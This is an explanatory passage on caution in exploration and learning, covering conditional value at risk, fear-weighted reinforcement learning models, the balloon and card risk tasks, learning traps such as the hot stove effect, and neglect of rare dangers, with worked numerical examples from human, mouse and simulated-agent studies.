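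The size of the reserve affects whether exploring is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a forager with five points can try an unknown place, find nothing and return to the berries with three points, having learned something useful. A forager with two points who finds nothing starves, but gathering would have kept them alive for another day. A forager with one point starves even if they gather, so they have nothing to lose by exploring. The case for exploring is weakest when the reserve is low but a safe choice remains.

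## Giving bad outcomes extra weight: tail risk and fear

A forager with one point of energy left has good reason to fear a failed hunt, because it would starve. But people and animals may also avoid bad outcomes more strongly than the consequences justify. Following a 2015 survey by García and Fernández, Mahajan and Seymour's review distinguishes two ways to build such caution into a learner. A method can change the learner's goal, or it can keep the goal and change how the learner explores.

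Two cooks might avoid the same risky recipe for different reasons. One judges recipes by their worst results instead of their average, and may still do so after years of practice. The other wants the best dinners on average, but is nervous in an unfamiliar kitchen and relaxes as surprises become rarer.

### The average of the worst cases

A simple way to change the goal is to subtract a penalty for variance from the average payoff. Mahajan and Seymour point out that this penalizes good surprises as much as bad ones. Suppose one gamble pays 10 with 95% probability and loses 40 otherwise, while another pays 5 with 95% probability and 55 otherwise. Both average 7.5 with a variance of 118.75, so a variance penalty treats them alike, even though only the first can produce a loss.

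Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average payoff in the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible payoff. A smaller α therefore means more caution. For the first gamble, the worst 10% of cases consist of the 5% in which it pays −40 and another 5% in which it pays 10, so

CVaR = (0.05 × (−40) + 0.05 × 10)/0.1 = −15.

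For any α of at least 0.05, the same calculation gives 10 − 2.5/α.

| Fraction of worst cases, α | CVaR of the gamble | Choice between the gamble and a sure 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | Gamble |
| 0.625 | 6 | Either |
| 0.25 | 0 | Sure 6 |
| 0.1 | −15 | Sure 6 |
| 0.05 | −40 | Sure 6 |

The preference flips at α = 0.625, so someone who ignores the best 40% of cases would turn down a gamble that wins on average.

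Many papers define CVaR as the average of the payoffs below a cut-off, the α-quantile. This works for payoffs that vary smoothly, but in the example the cut-off falls in the middle of a single outcome. Averaging only the payoffs below 10 gives −40, and including 10 itself gives 7.5. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, use a general formula that avoids the problem:

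CVaR = the maximum over ν of ν − E[max(ν − Z, 0)]/α,

where Z is the payoff and E is the average. The maximum here is at ν = 10, which gives 10 − (0.05 × 50)/0.1 = −15. The cut-off on its own would be a poor measure of danger, because it would stay at 10 even if the loss were 4,000 instead of 40.

Loss aversion can lead to the same choice for a different reason. If losses count λ times as much as gains, the gamble is worth 9.5 − 2λ, so anyone with a λ above 1.75 takes the sure 6. Adding 40 to every payoff separates the two explanations. The choice is then between a sure 46 and a 95% chance of 50. Neither option includes a loss, so loss aversion no longer applies. The CVaR of each option rises by 40, so someone who judges by the worst 10% still refuses the gamble.

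CVaR is also closely related to the lower-confidence-bound rule from the threshold experiments. If a person's belief about a payoff follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the CVaR for α = 0.1 is m − 1.75s, which is a lower confidence bound. The lower-confidence-bound rule predicted people's choices less well than the probability-of-being-safe rule did. SafeOpt's pessimistic estimate, m − 3s, is the average of roughly the worst 0.35% of cases.

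None of this helps against a danger the explorer doesn't know about. Someone who relied only on experience and had never seen the gamble lose would estimate its CVaR as 10 for every α.

### Caution over several steps

A person who applies the same α at every step may not keep to their own plans. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who judges by the worst 10% of cases. The journey goes smoothly 90% of the time, for a reward of 2. Otherwise the traveller reaches a fork and chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with 90% probability and −2 otherwise.

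Before leaving, the traveller plans to gamble at the fork. The worst 10% of journeys are the ones that reach the fork, and gambling there averages 0.7, which is better than settling for 0. On arriving, the traveller looks at the worst 10% of what can still happen. In those cases the gamble fails and pays −2, so they settle for 0 instead.

The traveller can avoid this inconsistency in two ways. With precommitted CVaR, the traveller judges the whole journey at the start and sticks to the plan, which here means using the ordinary average at the fork. With nested CVaR, the traveller applies α at every step to values that already include the pessimism of later steps.

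Nesting can make a person extremely timid. Suppose each step of a trip carries a 5% chance of death. A nested traveller with α = 0.1 considers only the worst 10% of cases at each step. Death makes up half of those cases, so the traveller treats it as 50% likely. The real chance of surviving ten steps is about 60%, but this traveller acts as if it were about 0.1%.

Gagne and Dayan also simulated agents on a grid above a lava pit. The reward was 3 for reaching the goal, −2 for quitting and −15 for falling into the lava. With α = 0.18, the precommitted agent headed for the goal from every square, and the nested agent quit at the start. An agent that reapplied α without nesting set out for the goal but turned back if it slipped towards the lava. Because the same α can produce three kinds of behaviour, it is hard to treat α as a direct measure of how cautious someone is.

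### Tail risk in human planning

Gagne and Dayan looked for tail-risk aversion in people by reanalysing choices in the two-step task. On each of 200 trials, a person first chooses between two pictures. Each picture leads to its own pair of coloured squares 70% of the time and to the other picture's pair 30% of the time. The person then picks a square, which either pays or doesn't. The chance of a payoff drifts over time, so people must keep learning.

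Two models were compared using data from 792 people who responded on every trial. In both models, people track an average and an uncertainty for each square, but one model uses only the average and the other uses CVaR. After a penalty for its two extra parameters, the CVaR model was slightly better overall. It was better for only 40.2% of individuals, but for many of them the improvement was substantial, and many had an estimated α below 0.2.

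People who give bad outcomes extra weight can easily look stubborn or slow to learn. Suppose a familiar option has an estimated payoff of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a neglected one has an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Someone who judges each option by the average of its worst 10% of possible payoffs (its CVaR) scores them at 0.27 and −0.03 and stays with the familiar option, despite its lower estimate. In a simulation where a familiar option stopped giving rewards, a player who used averages switched on trial 10, while the most cautious player waited until trial 13. When Gagne and Dayan added CVaR to the model, their estimates of people's tendency to repeat choices fell and their estimates of learning speed rose. Some tendency to repeat remained, so caution doesn't fully explain it.

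The worst outcome in this task is a trial without a reward, so the "tail" is mostly the possibility that a square gives a reward less often than the person thinks. A low α may therefore reflect a dislike of unknown odds as much as a dislike of risk. The task is also too short to show which of the three forms of CVaR people use. We don't yet know whether the same people would be cautious about a rare disaster.

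### Mice and an unfamiliar object

*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) applied nested CVaR to a situation closer to real danger. Akiti and colleagues had recorded 26 mice in a familiar arena after placing a harmless new object near one corner. All the mice first approached it cautiously, with their tails behind them. Twelve "brave" mice later approached with their tails exposed, explored intensively for a while and then lost interest. Five "intermediate" mice also began approaching with their tails exposed but kept visiting at a steady rate. Nine "timid" mice remained cautious.

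In the model, a mouse weighs the possible benefit of exploring against an imagined predator. The chance that the predator has noticed the mouse by step t of a visit is

h(t) = 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θₜ),

where each θ is the additional danger at one step. This chance can only rise during a visit, which gives the mouse a reason to retreat and come back later. Each visit that ends safely lowers its estimate of the danger for the steps it has stayed, and therefore for longer visits too. The urge to explore runs down near the object and builds up again elsewhere.

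The model reproduced the main differences between the groups. Shen and Dayan's estimates suggested that timid mice had lower values of α and firmer beliefs that long visits are dangerous. But a low α and a pessimistic belief had nearly the same effect, so the data could not separate them. A model with no tail-risk aversion, in which the mice differed only in their beliefs, fitted equally well. Varying only α gave a worse fit, because it couldn't explain why some mice found medium visits acceptable and long ones too dangerous.

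A separate group of nine mice already knew the object but encountered it in a new setting. Their estimated α was higher than that of the brave mice in the main experiment, which is odd if α is a stable trait. Shen and Dayan note that the overlap between α and beliefs makes it impossible to tell whether the difference is real.

### What the balloon and card tasks measure

Behaviour in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task raises the same difficulty. In *Greater Risk Taking in Cosmetic Surgery Acceptance and History*, Jenkinson, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues (2024) gave participants 20 balloons, and each pump was worth 5 pence. On every pump, the computer drew one of 116 numbers without replacing it, and one of the numbers burst the balloon. The chance of a burst was therefore 1/116 on the first pump, 1/115 on the second, and so on. Participants did not know these odds.

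A balloon survives k pumps with a probability of 1 − k/116, so a plan to stop after k pumps earns an average of

5k(1 − k/116) pence.

The best plan is to pump 58 times, which earns an average of 145 pence per balloon. The 265 women in the main sample averaged 31.5 pumps on the balloons they cashed in. Someone who always stopped there would average about 115 pence, a fifth less than the best plan earns. *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a version with 128 possible bursting points, in which the best plan is 64 pumps.

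Counting only cashed-in balloons can make people look more cautious than they are, because a balloon is more likely to burst when the person plans more pumps. For example, a person who alternates between planning 20 and 60 pumps plans 40 on average, but the balloons they cash in average about 35.

At least two kinds of player would stop after 31 pumps. The first knows the true odds but judges each plan by its average payoff in the worst 54% of cases, which is its CVaR at α = 0.54. For a plan of k pumps, this is 5k(1 − k/(116α)), which is highest at k = 58α, or about 31. The second cares only about average earnings but wrongly believes that every pump has the same 1-in-32 chance of bursting the balloon, which also makes 31 pumps the best plan.

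The mistaken belief is quite plausible. Research on the task by Wallsten and colleagues (2005) found that the best model of people's choices assumed a constant chance of bursting, even though the true chance rose with each pump. Such a belief could also last. *Mathematical Modeling of Risk-Taking in Bipolar Disorder* describes a standard learning model in which people update the belief between balloons:

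burst probability = 1 − (φ + η × safe pumps)/(1 + η × all pumps).

Here φ is the initial belief that a pump is safe, and η is the speed of learning. Someone who planned to stop at 31 pumps on each of 20 balloons would make about 540 pumps and burst about five balloons. If they began by believing that each pump had a 1 in 32 (3.1%) chance of bursting the balloon, and their η was 0.001, they would still put that chance at about 2.4% at the end.

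In *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024) simulated players with different beliefs and values of α. Each player had five balloons, could pump each one up to eight times and had to learn the balloons' constant chance of bursting. The effect of α on exploration depended on the players' beliefs. Precommitted players were also more cautious than nested ones, the reverse of the lava-pit example.

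For example, suppose a player can pump a balloon up to eight times. Each pump has a 10% chance of bursting the balloon and otherwise adds one point, and α is 0.6. A nested player treats the chance of a burst on each pump as 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, and stops after five pumps. A precommitted player compares whole plans by their worst 60% of cases. Each extra pump makes losing everything a larger share of those cases, so the best plan is four pumps. A player who cares about the average uses all eight. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd had not yet compared their simulations with human choices.

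The Columbia Card Task removes much of the uncertainty, because players know how many loss cards there are and what each card is worth. The training data for *Centaur* (2024), a language model that predicts human choices, include a card game of this kind. In one round with three loss cards, each gain card added 10 points and each loss card subtracted 500. The player turned over four cards, stopped and earned 40 points.

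With the standard deck of 32 cards, turning over four in that round carries a 34% chance of hitting a loss card and loses about 139 points on average, so the best plan would be to turn over none. If the deck had only one loss card, worth −250, turning over six would make sense. One lucky round isn't enough to conclude that people are generally reckless, but it is a reason not to conclude from the balloon results that they are generally too cautious.

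Several researchers doubt that the balloon task measures a person's attitude to risk at all. De Groot and Thurik (2018), in *Disentangling Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that it measures decisions under uncertainty, because players don't know the odds. De Groot (2020), in *Burst Beliefs*, warns that ignoring the task's shortcomings can produce both false positives and false negatives. Jenkinson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use models to separate early choices, when players know little, from later ones.

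Steiner and Frey argued that the task's balloons behave unlike real ones, so they tested more realistic versions with 772 and 632 people (summarized in University of Basel, 2021). Participants formed more accurate beliefs about how far to pump, but their scores did not agree any better with other measures of risk-taking, which suggests that wrong beliefs about the balloons are not the task's only problem.

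Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues combined data on more than 350 measures of risk preference from over 575,000 respondents. They found that different measures agreed poorly with one another, and that behavioural measures were less stable over time than self-reports. But *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* notes that, in a large comparison, the balloon task correlated with self-reports better than any other behavioural measure did. The task may still be useful for comparing groups, but a person's number of pumps can't be read as their α.

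### A separate memory for punishment

Caution can also come from a change in how a learner explores. In Mahajan and colleagues' model, a fear system nudges an ordinary reward-seeking learner towards withdrawal, more strongly when recent outcomes have been surprising. The model works in five steps, where η is the speed of learning and γ reduces the value of later outcomes.

1. The reward-seeking learner estimates the value Q of each action a in each situation s. After receiving an outcome R, which is negative for a punishment, and reaching a new situation s′, it computes a prediction error and corrects its estimate:

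   δ = R + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

   Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η·δ.

2. The fear system keeps only the punishment, p = −min(R, 0), and learns how much of it to expect in each situation:

   V(s) ← V(s) + η·(p + γ·V(s′) − V(s)).

3. A running average Ω tracks the size of recent prediction errors, where c sets how quickly it changes:

   Ω ← (1 − cη)·Ω + cη·|δ|.

4. The weight on fear is ω = min(κΩ, 1), where κ is a scaling factor.

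5. Withdrawal gets the score (1 − ω)·Q + ω·V, and every other action gets (1 − ω)·Q. The softmax formula then turns the scores into choice probabilities.

V doesn't include rewards, so later rewards can't cancel the memory of a punishment. They can only reduce its influence by making outcomes more predictable, which lowers ω.

Suppose going forward has a Q of 0.5, withdrawing has a Q of 0.2, and the expected punishment V is 0.6. With ω = 0.1, the scores are 0.45 for going forward and 0.24 for withdrawing. With ω = 0.5, they are 0.25 and 0.40. Withdrawing scores higher whenever ω is above one third.

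In their first simulation, Mahajan and colleagues set η to 0.1, c to 0.6 and κ to 6.5. With these settings, one prediction error of size 1 raises ω from 0 to 0.39, which is enough to make the learner in the example withdraw. Each step without a surprise then lowers ω by 6%. If the other values stay the same, the learner prefers to go forward again after three such steps.

The formula for Ω uses the absolute size of the error, so in the simulations an unexpected reward also increases the weight on fear. In the model, a person who finds money in a dangerous street might become more wary of the street because the money was a surprise. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that this simple measure can't distinguish different kinds of uncertainty.

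The simulated learner also has no protection from its first injury, because ω and V both start at zero and it can learn fear only by getting hurt. An animal or AI agent that could not survive that injury would need some other protection, such as an inborn fear of the unfamiliar.

### Safety and efficiency in simulated mazes

Mahajan and colleagues use the term "safety-efficiency trade-off" for the conflict between avoiding harm and learning quickly. They measure safety by the total pain a learner suffers during training, and efficiency by the number of steps it takes to reach its goal. Unlike the choice between exploring and exploiting, this trade-off exists only when something can do harm.

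Their first maze had a goal with a reward of 1 and several painful squares that each carried a penalty of 0.1. Moves went astray 10% of the time. The researchers ran each learner through 1,000 episodes and averaged the results of ten runs. Among learners with a fixed weight on fear, raising ω from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the pain but increased the number of steps. At 0.9, the learner did badly on both pain and steps. It avoided painful squares so strongly that it kept missing the goal, and the longer it wandered, the more often it slipped onto them.

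A learner with a flexible weight was almost as safe as the one with a fixed weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its weight started high and settled at 0.42 because the random slips never became predictable.

This comparison favoured the flexible learner because the researchers searched for the settings that gave it the best balance of pain and steps in each maze. They claim only that good settings exist. Their main comparison also had no fixed weight between 0.1 and 0.5. Testing one near 0.42 would have shown more clearly how much of the benefit came from adjusting the weight and how much from ending up at a moderate value.

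In a T-shaped maze, caution led to smaller rewards. The left arm held a reward of 0.1. The right arm held a reward of 1, but reaching it meant crossing painful squares, for a penalty of at least 0.5. A learner without fear chose the two arms about equally often, because the larger reward was only slightly better after discounting and the penalty. With higher fixed weights on fear, the learner discovered less of the right arm's value. This caution would help someone who could not survive a penalty of 0.5, but anyone else would miss an opportunity.

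In a third maze, with three routes that differed in how painful they were, raising the fixed weight improved safety up to a weight of 0.7, compared with 0.5 in the first maze. The best amount of fear therefore depends on the environment, and a learner can't know it in advance. Mahajan and Seymour cite theoretical results that point to a similar trade-off in other methods. For example, tighter limits on harm make learning about rewards slower.

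### Jellyfish in virtual reality

To test the model, Mahajan and colleagues showed 28 people a series of 240 jellyfish in four colours through a virtual-reality headset. On each trial, participants chose to touch the jellyfish or pull their hand back, and then might receive an electric shock. The researchers set the shock at 80% of the strongest level each person was willing to tolerate, so mistakes hurt more than in experiments where people lose a few cents.

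For two colours, the right response (touching for one, withdrawing for the other) avoided the shock 80% of the time throughout. For the other two, the chance of a shock in the first half was 50% whatever people did, and in the second half the right response avoided it 80% of the time. This change was meant to make outcomes less uncertain.

Participants received 89 shocks on average. Random responses would have led to 120 and perfect ones to 66, so they avoided a little more than half of the avoidable shocks. If the model of fear is right, people should withdraw too often when outcomes are uncertain, withdraw faster than they approach, and become less biased toward withdrawing as they learn.

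Simple measures of choices and reaction times provided no statistically significant evidence for this. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the lack of evidence to noise, since one mistaken withdrawal looks the same whether it comes from fear or from trying something out. Their support for the theory comes from comparing four models: a basic learner, one that adds a preference for touching or withdrawing, one that also adds a fixed weight on fear, and one that makes that weight flexible. The flexible model predicted people's choices best, whether or not the researchers included reaction times. Its estimated weight on fear fell during the session.

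The largest improvement, however, came from the simple preference, which for most people was for touching the jellyfish. The second largest came from making the weight on fear flexible.

The design also makes it hard to say why fear declined. Uncertainty always fell from the first half to the second, so practice, fatigue or getting used to the shocks could have produced the same pattern. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would include jellyfish that become less predictable. They had hoped to compare the results with skin and brain recordings, but movement made these too noisy to use.

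The experiment doesn't test the trade-off, since there were no rewards to pursue and a shock did not end the session. It also can't show that fear is a separate system because, as Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge, a single learner that gives punishments more weight might behave in much the same way. Their reasons for preferring two systems come mainly from brain research.

### Telling tail risk from fear

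The two accounts seem to make opposite predictions about someone who knows an environment well. A person with a low α should keep taking the sure 6, however often they have seen the gamble played. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) shows that an agent that maximizes CVaR while learning is averse both to its ignorance of the environment and to chance. Experience removes only the ignorance, so the aversion to chance remains. Fear, by contrast, should fade as surprises become rarer.

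But even someone who knows the odds keeps making prediction errors when outcomes are random. A person who expects the gamble's average of 7.5 is wrong by 2.5 points whenever it pays 10 and by 47.5 whenever it pays −40. These errors keep the weight on fear above zero, as the random slips did in the maze. If an option's outcome is certain, its CVaR equals its payoff for any α. Both accounts therefore predict little extra caution in a fully predictable place and continuing caution in a place with known but random dangers.

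How people respond to recent events should distinguish CVaR from the fear model better. Under CVaR, someone who knows the odds of a gamble and has a stable α has no reason to choose differently just after a loss. In the fear model, the loss is a large prediction error, so the person should be more inclined to withdraw for a while. The fear model also predicts fast withdrawals and slow approaches, whereas CVaR alone gives no reason to expect a difference in speed.

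Existing data do not settle the matter. Gagne and Dayan did not test a model with a separate memory for punishment, and Mahajan and colleagues did not test a CVaR model. The two-step task contains no punishments, so the fear system would have nothing to learn unless people experience a missing reward as a punishment. In the jellyfish task, touching and withdrawing were equally dangerous when the jellyfish was an uncontrollable colour. Someone who had learned this would assign both actions the same CVaR, so CVaR would give them no reason to prefer withdrawing.

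Pessimism is a further possibility, as the mice and the balloons show, and it can concern a person's own future actions as well as the world. Mahajan and Seymour describe a model by Zorowitz and colleagues in which people value the next situation as

(1 − b) × best action + b × worst action,

where b reflects how much they doubt that they will act well. Suppose a cliff path is worth 10 to a walker who stays on it and −40 to one who steps off. A walker with b = 0.1 values it at 5 and prefers a safe road worth 6. A guard rail would change this walker's mind. It would make no difference to someone who trusts their own footing but fears a rockfall.

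A balloon task that shows the burst odds on the screen could separate some of these explanations. A player who stopped early only because they misjudged the odds should pump further once they see the true odds. A player with a low α should still stop early. A player whose caution comes from recent surprises should stop earlier than usual on the next balloon after a burst, even though the screen shows the odds have not changed.

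## What caution fails to learn, and which dangers it misses

A player in the balloon game who overestimates the chance of a burst and always stops early never sees how much more the balloons could have been pumped. This is a learning trap, a wrong belief that survives because it stops the learner from collecting the evidence against it. People who learn from their own experience also make the opposite mistake of neglecting a danger that is too rare to have hurt them yet.

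### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) argued in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that people can look risk averse without disliking risk. They called the mechanism the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided even cold ones. Someone who has an unlucky meal at a good restaurant doesn't go back, so they never learn that it's good, whereas a lucky meal at a poor restaurant brings them back to find out that it's poor. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, describes this as an asymmetry in which people are less likely to correct underestimates than overestimates.

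Suppose a good option gives a good result 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If everyone with a bad first result drops the option for good, 30% of learners stay wrong about it. The others may have bad luck later. If they leave as soon as bad results outnumber good ones, the share w of learners who end up leaving satisfies

w = 0.3 + 0.7w²,

because a learner whose first result is good has to fall behind by one twice. The solution is w = 3/7, or 43%. If the odds are reversed, so that the option is bad, the same rule makes every learner leave sooner or later, and no one stays wrong.

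People can develop this bias without giving up an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who choose an option less often when they think it is worse. Suppose an option pays 1 or 0 with equal odds. People who first receive 1 try it nine more times, and people who first receive 0 try it once more. The first group's estimates average 0.55 and the second group's 0.25, so the overall average is 0.40, although the option is worth 0.50.

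A learning trap is not by itself evidence of excessive fear, because leaving an option after a bad result can still be the right decision. If an option is equally likely to be the good or the bad one above, a bad first result lowers the chance that it is good to 30%. With a gain or loss of 1 per try, another try would lose 0.16 on average. A learner with one pick left should stop, even though this rule leaves 30% of the people with a good option wrong about it.

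### Children and adults with a hidden rule

Generalization makes the problem worse, because one bad result can put a person off a whole category. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, showed that people readily fall into this trap when they consider only one feature of their options. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, adapted their task for children.

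Participants saw 16 blocks, one at a time, and chose whether to put each on a machine. The blocks had black or white markings in either spots or stripes. Three of the four combinations won one star or sticker, and the fourth, for example white stripes, lost two. If participants put a block away, their total stayed the same and they didn't find out whether it would have won or lost. Someone who saw white stripes lose and black stripes win might conclude that all white blocks lose, so they would avoid white spots and never find out that these win. Everyone started with four stars or stickers. Someone who applied the correct rule perfectly would finish with 16, and someone who applied a one-feature rule perfectly would finish with 12.

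In the first study, 42 adults played online and tried only 59% of the winning blocks. Afterwards, 10% of them classified all four combinations correctly, while 69% followed a rule based on colour or pattern alone. In the second study, 64 children aged 4 to 7 tried 84% of the winning blocks, and 70% classified the combinations correctly. That last figure is too high, because the researchers excluded 31 other children whose answers contradicted what they had seen.

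The third study dropped this exclusion and compared 64 children with 45 adults. Before seeing the results, participants also guessed whether each of the first four blocks would win.

| Age group | Winning blocks tried | Estimated chance of trying a block they expected to lose | Average final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 89% | 76% | 8.75 |
| 6–7 | 77% | 29% | 10.53 |
| Adults | 70% | 6% | 11.16 |

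The odds of learning the correct rule instead of a one-feature rule were about 10 times as high for the younger children as for adults, and 3.4 times as high for the older children as for adults. Age made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for how many blocks a person had tried. The guesses also did not clearly differ between age groups, so Liquin and Gopnik conclude that children differ mainly in their willingness to risk a loss. But the groups' guesses were based on different evidence, since only 29% of adults had tried the second block, compared with 88% of the younger children.

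In a fourth study, the researchers chose which blocks went on the machine for 70 adults and 64 children aged 4 and 5. When participants saw all four combinations, 59% of children and 43% of adults found the correct rule. When one of the informative combinations was missing, 16% of children and 6% of adults did. Adults can therefore learn much better from the evidence that a child would collect.

Were the adults wrong to avoid the doubtful blocks? Suppose someone thinks a combination has a probability p of winning and expects to see n more blocks of that kind. Trying one gains n if the combination wins and loses 2 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile when

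p·n > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/(n + 2).

If all four blocks of a kind are still to come, a one-third chance of winning is enough to justify trying the doubtful combination, but if only one is left, the chance must exceed two thirds. Adults who always avoided the combination were therefore too cautious, unless they were fairly sure it would lose.

The children explored for more than information, though. At the end of the fourth study, the researchers told participants the rule and gave them four more blocks. Children still tried 57% of the losing blocks, while adults tried 7%. With this game's payoffs, children who knew the correct rule gained an average of 1.69 stickers from the four blocks, fewer than the 2 an adult would have gained by following the mistaken one-feature rule. A longer game would not have helped the children unless they had become more selective. In a task where the first loss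 ends the round, children who behaved this way would rarely last long.

The comparison between ages has other weaknesses. Children handled real blocks and could see the ones they had already tried, sorted into winners and losers, while adults watched videos without this memory aid. When the researchers asked about blue blocks instead of yellow ones, the children's advantage was no longer statistically significant. Liquin and Gopnik also cite evidence that people don't learn until later adolescence to explore strategically, that is, when the information will be useful later.

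### Anxiety and avoidance

Liquin and Gopnik give the example of a person who stops flying after one bad flight and so never learns that most flights are fine. Some laboratory evidence supports this account of anxiety. *Generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior based on de novo categorical knowledge* describes an experiment in which cards from a high-reward deck led to pictures from a category, such as animals, that participants had learned to associate with an electrical stimulus. These participants avoided the deck more than a control group did and so gave up rewards. But results vary between such experiments, possibly because avoidance requires physical effort in some and means missing a reward in others.

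These experiments create a fear in the laboratory, so they don't show that anxious people explore less. Trier and colleagues' fish game gave mixed results on that question, so anxiety may reduce some kinds of information seeking but not all.

Avoidance can also begin without a bad experience. *Avoidance learning*, a review of theories, notes that people can learn to fear dogs by watching someone who is afraid of them or by hearing that dogs often attack. This avoidance is just as hard to unlearn, because people who avoid dogs still never meet a friendly one.

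### Dangers too rare to notice

Suppose a tool causes serious harm in 1% of uses. About 82% of people who use it 20 times will see no harm (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), the same result they would get with a safe tool. A person would need about 300 uses to have a 95% chance of encountering the harm. Even if the tool caused harm in 14% of uses, about 5% of people would see none in 20 uses. If the harm is fatal, no surviving user has experienced it, however dangerous the tool is.

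In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested how people choose when they have to discover the odds themselves. Half of their 100 students read descriptions of pairs of gambles. The other half sampled each gamble by clicking a button, for free and as often as they liked, before making one choice for real money. One pair offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who sampled. Most of the students who sampled therefore risked the larger loss.

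The typical student sampled 15 times per pair, or about seven times per gamble. Someone who samples a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a 10% event. Across all six pairs, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its odds implied. Fox and Hadar have argued that such unlucky samples explain the effect. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, reply that people underweight rare events beyond what sampling error can explain. If Barron and Ursino are right, a representative record would not be enough, because people would still pay too little attention to the disasters in it.

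In a bandit task with many options, neglecting rare events can lead to too much exploration as well as too little. *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives* (Teodorescu and Erev, 2013) gave 20 students a screen of 144 identical keys and 100 picks in each of two games. A key affected a student's earnings only the first time the student pressed it. In the "rare disasters" game, a new key gained 1 shekel with 90% probability and lost 10 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1. In the "rare treasures" game, a new key lost 1 with 90% probability and gained 10 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.1. By the last 20 picks, students tried new keys 69% of the time in the disasters game, where exploring lost money on average, but only 31% of the time in the treasures game, where it made money.

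Teodorescu and Erev explain this with a model in which people recall a few past results and follow whichever strategy did better in them. The fitted model uses samples of one to eight results, so few that one disaster outweighs all the gains. A person therefore keeps exploring only if the sample contains no disaster. The chance of that is 0.9ⁿ for n results, averaging 64% over the eight sample sizes. By the same reasoning, people should explore 36% of the time in the treasure game. Both figures are close to what the students did, although the full model also includes some random choices.

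Carelessness did not cause the students' mistakes. When exploring always cost 1 shekel, another group explored in only 13% of the last 20 picks. When it always cost 10, they explored in 17%, so a larger loss did not make them more careful. A third experiment, with 40 students and ten different sets of payoffs, confirmed the main result. Students chose the better strategy 66% of the time when the most common result favored it, but only 32% when the most common result favored the other strategy.

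The hot stove effect was weak in these games. Rare gains and rare losses had similar effects, whereas a strong hot stove effect would have made rare losses more influential than rare gains. The losses were small, and none ended the game. In the first two experiments, the researchers also paid out only one randomly chosen pick per session, so most of the rare losses cost players nothing. The results therefore cover only rare, affordable losses, and people might be less relaxed about a danger they knew could be fatal.

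### Seeing what would have happened

A learning trap depends on people not seeing the outcomes of the options they avoid. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) gave 456 people a similar task, in which approaching a safe bee earned them 1 point and approaching a dangerous one lost them 3. When people saw outcomes only for the bees they approached, 21% ended up with a one-feature rule. When they also saw what would have happened if they had approached the bees they avoided, 5% did.

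The order in which people met the bees mattered too. When people saw no outcomes for the bees they avoided, 43% ended up in the trap if they met a dangerous bee before they had seen every kind of safe bee. Showing every kind of safe bee first still left 29% in the trap, compared with 21% when the order was random. Among people who didn't see outcomes for avoided bees, those who mostly used a one-feature rule finished with an average of 98 points, while those who mostly used the correct rule finished with 123, including the 50 points everyone started with.

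More information can lead to worse choices. In Otto and Love's *You don't want to know what you're missing* (2010), seeing forgone rewards made people much worse at maximizing their long-term gains, because it drew their attention to options with larger short-term rewards. This remedy also does little for rare dangers unless there are many outcomes to see. Someone who watches 20 uses of the tool above has the same 82% chance of missing the danger as someone who uses it 20 times, though watching is much safer.

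### Learning from other people

People can escape a trap by watching what others choose, even if they don't see the results. In *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025) had people learn about bees on their own, then showed them a virtual player's choices. Nearly 40% of trapped learners who watched a player with the correct rule found it themselves. So did about 30% of those who watched a player in a different trap, because that player approached some bees they had been avoiding. People who already knew the correct rule kept it whatever they saw. More practice alone seems to do little, as fewer than 5% of trapped learners escaped that way in an earlier experiment the paper cites.

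Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, found a similar benefit from watching a partner with the correct rule. A third of the trapped learners who did so escaped, compared with none of those who continued alone. Watching a partner in a different trap helped fewer than 10%. Hayes and colleagues suspect that their own participants worked out the other player's rule more easily because they watched a long, uninterrupted series of choices.

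That explanation fits another result from Budiono and colleagues. When trapped learners also read a description of the partner's correct rule, 80% escaped. If the partner was in a different trap, over 30% found the correct rule, but more than 15% adopted the partner's wrong one. In their follow-up, *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (2025), most trapped learners again stayed trapped after watching a partner with the correct rule, mainly because they had trouble inferring the rule from the partner's choices.

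To learn about rare dangers from others, people need to see outcomes as well as choices. Twenty colleagues who use a tool without hesitation may all have been lucky. If a danger occurs in 1% of uses, one person has an 82% chance of not seeing it in 20 uses. If ten people share honest records of 20 uses each, the chance that none of them sees it falls to 13%, and with 20 people it is below 2%. The records must include the people who were hurt, which is difficult if they have left or died. Groups can also fall into learning traps, such as the "collective hot stove effect" described by Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023), in which the asymmetry in correcting errors biases a group's opinion of an option.

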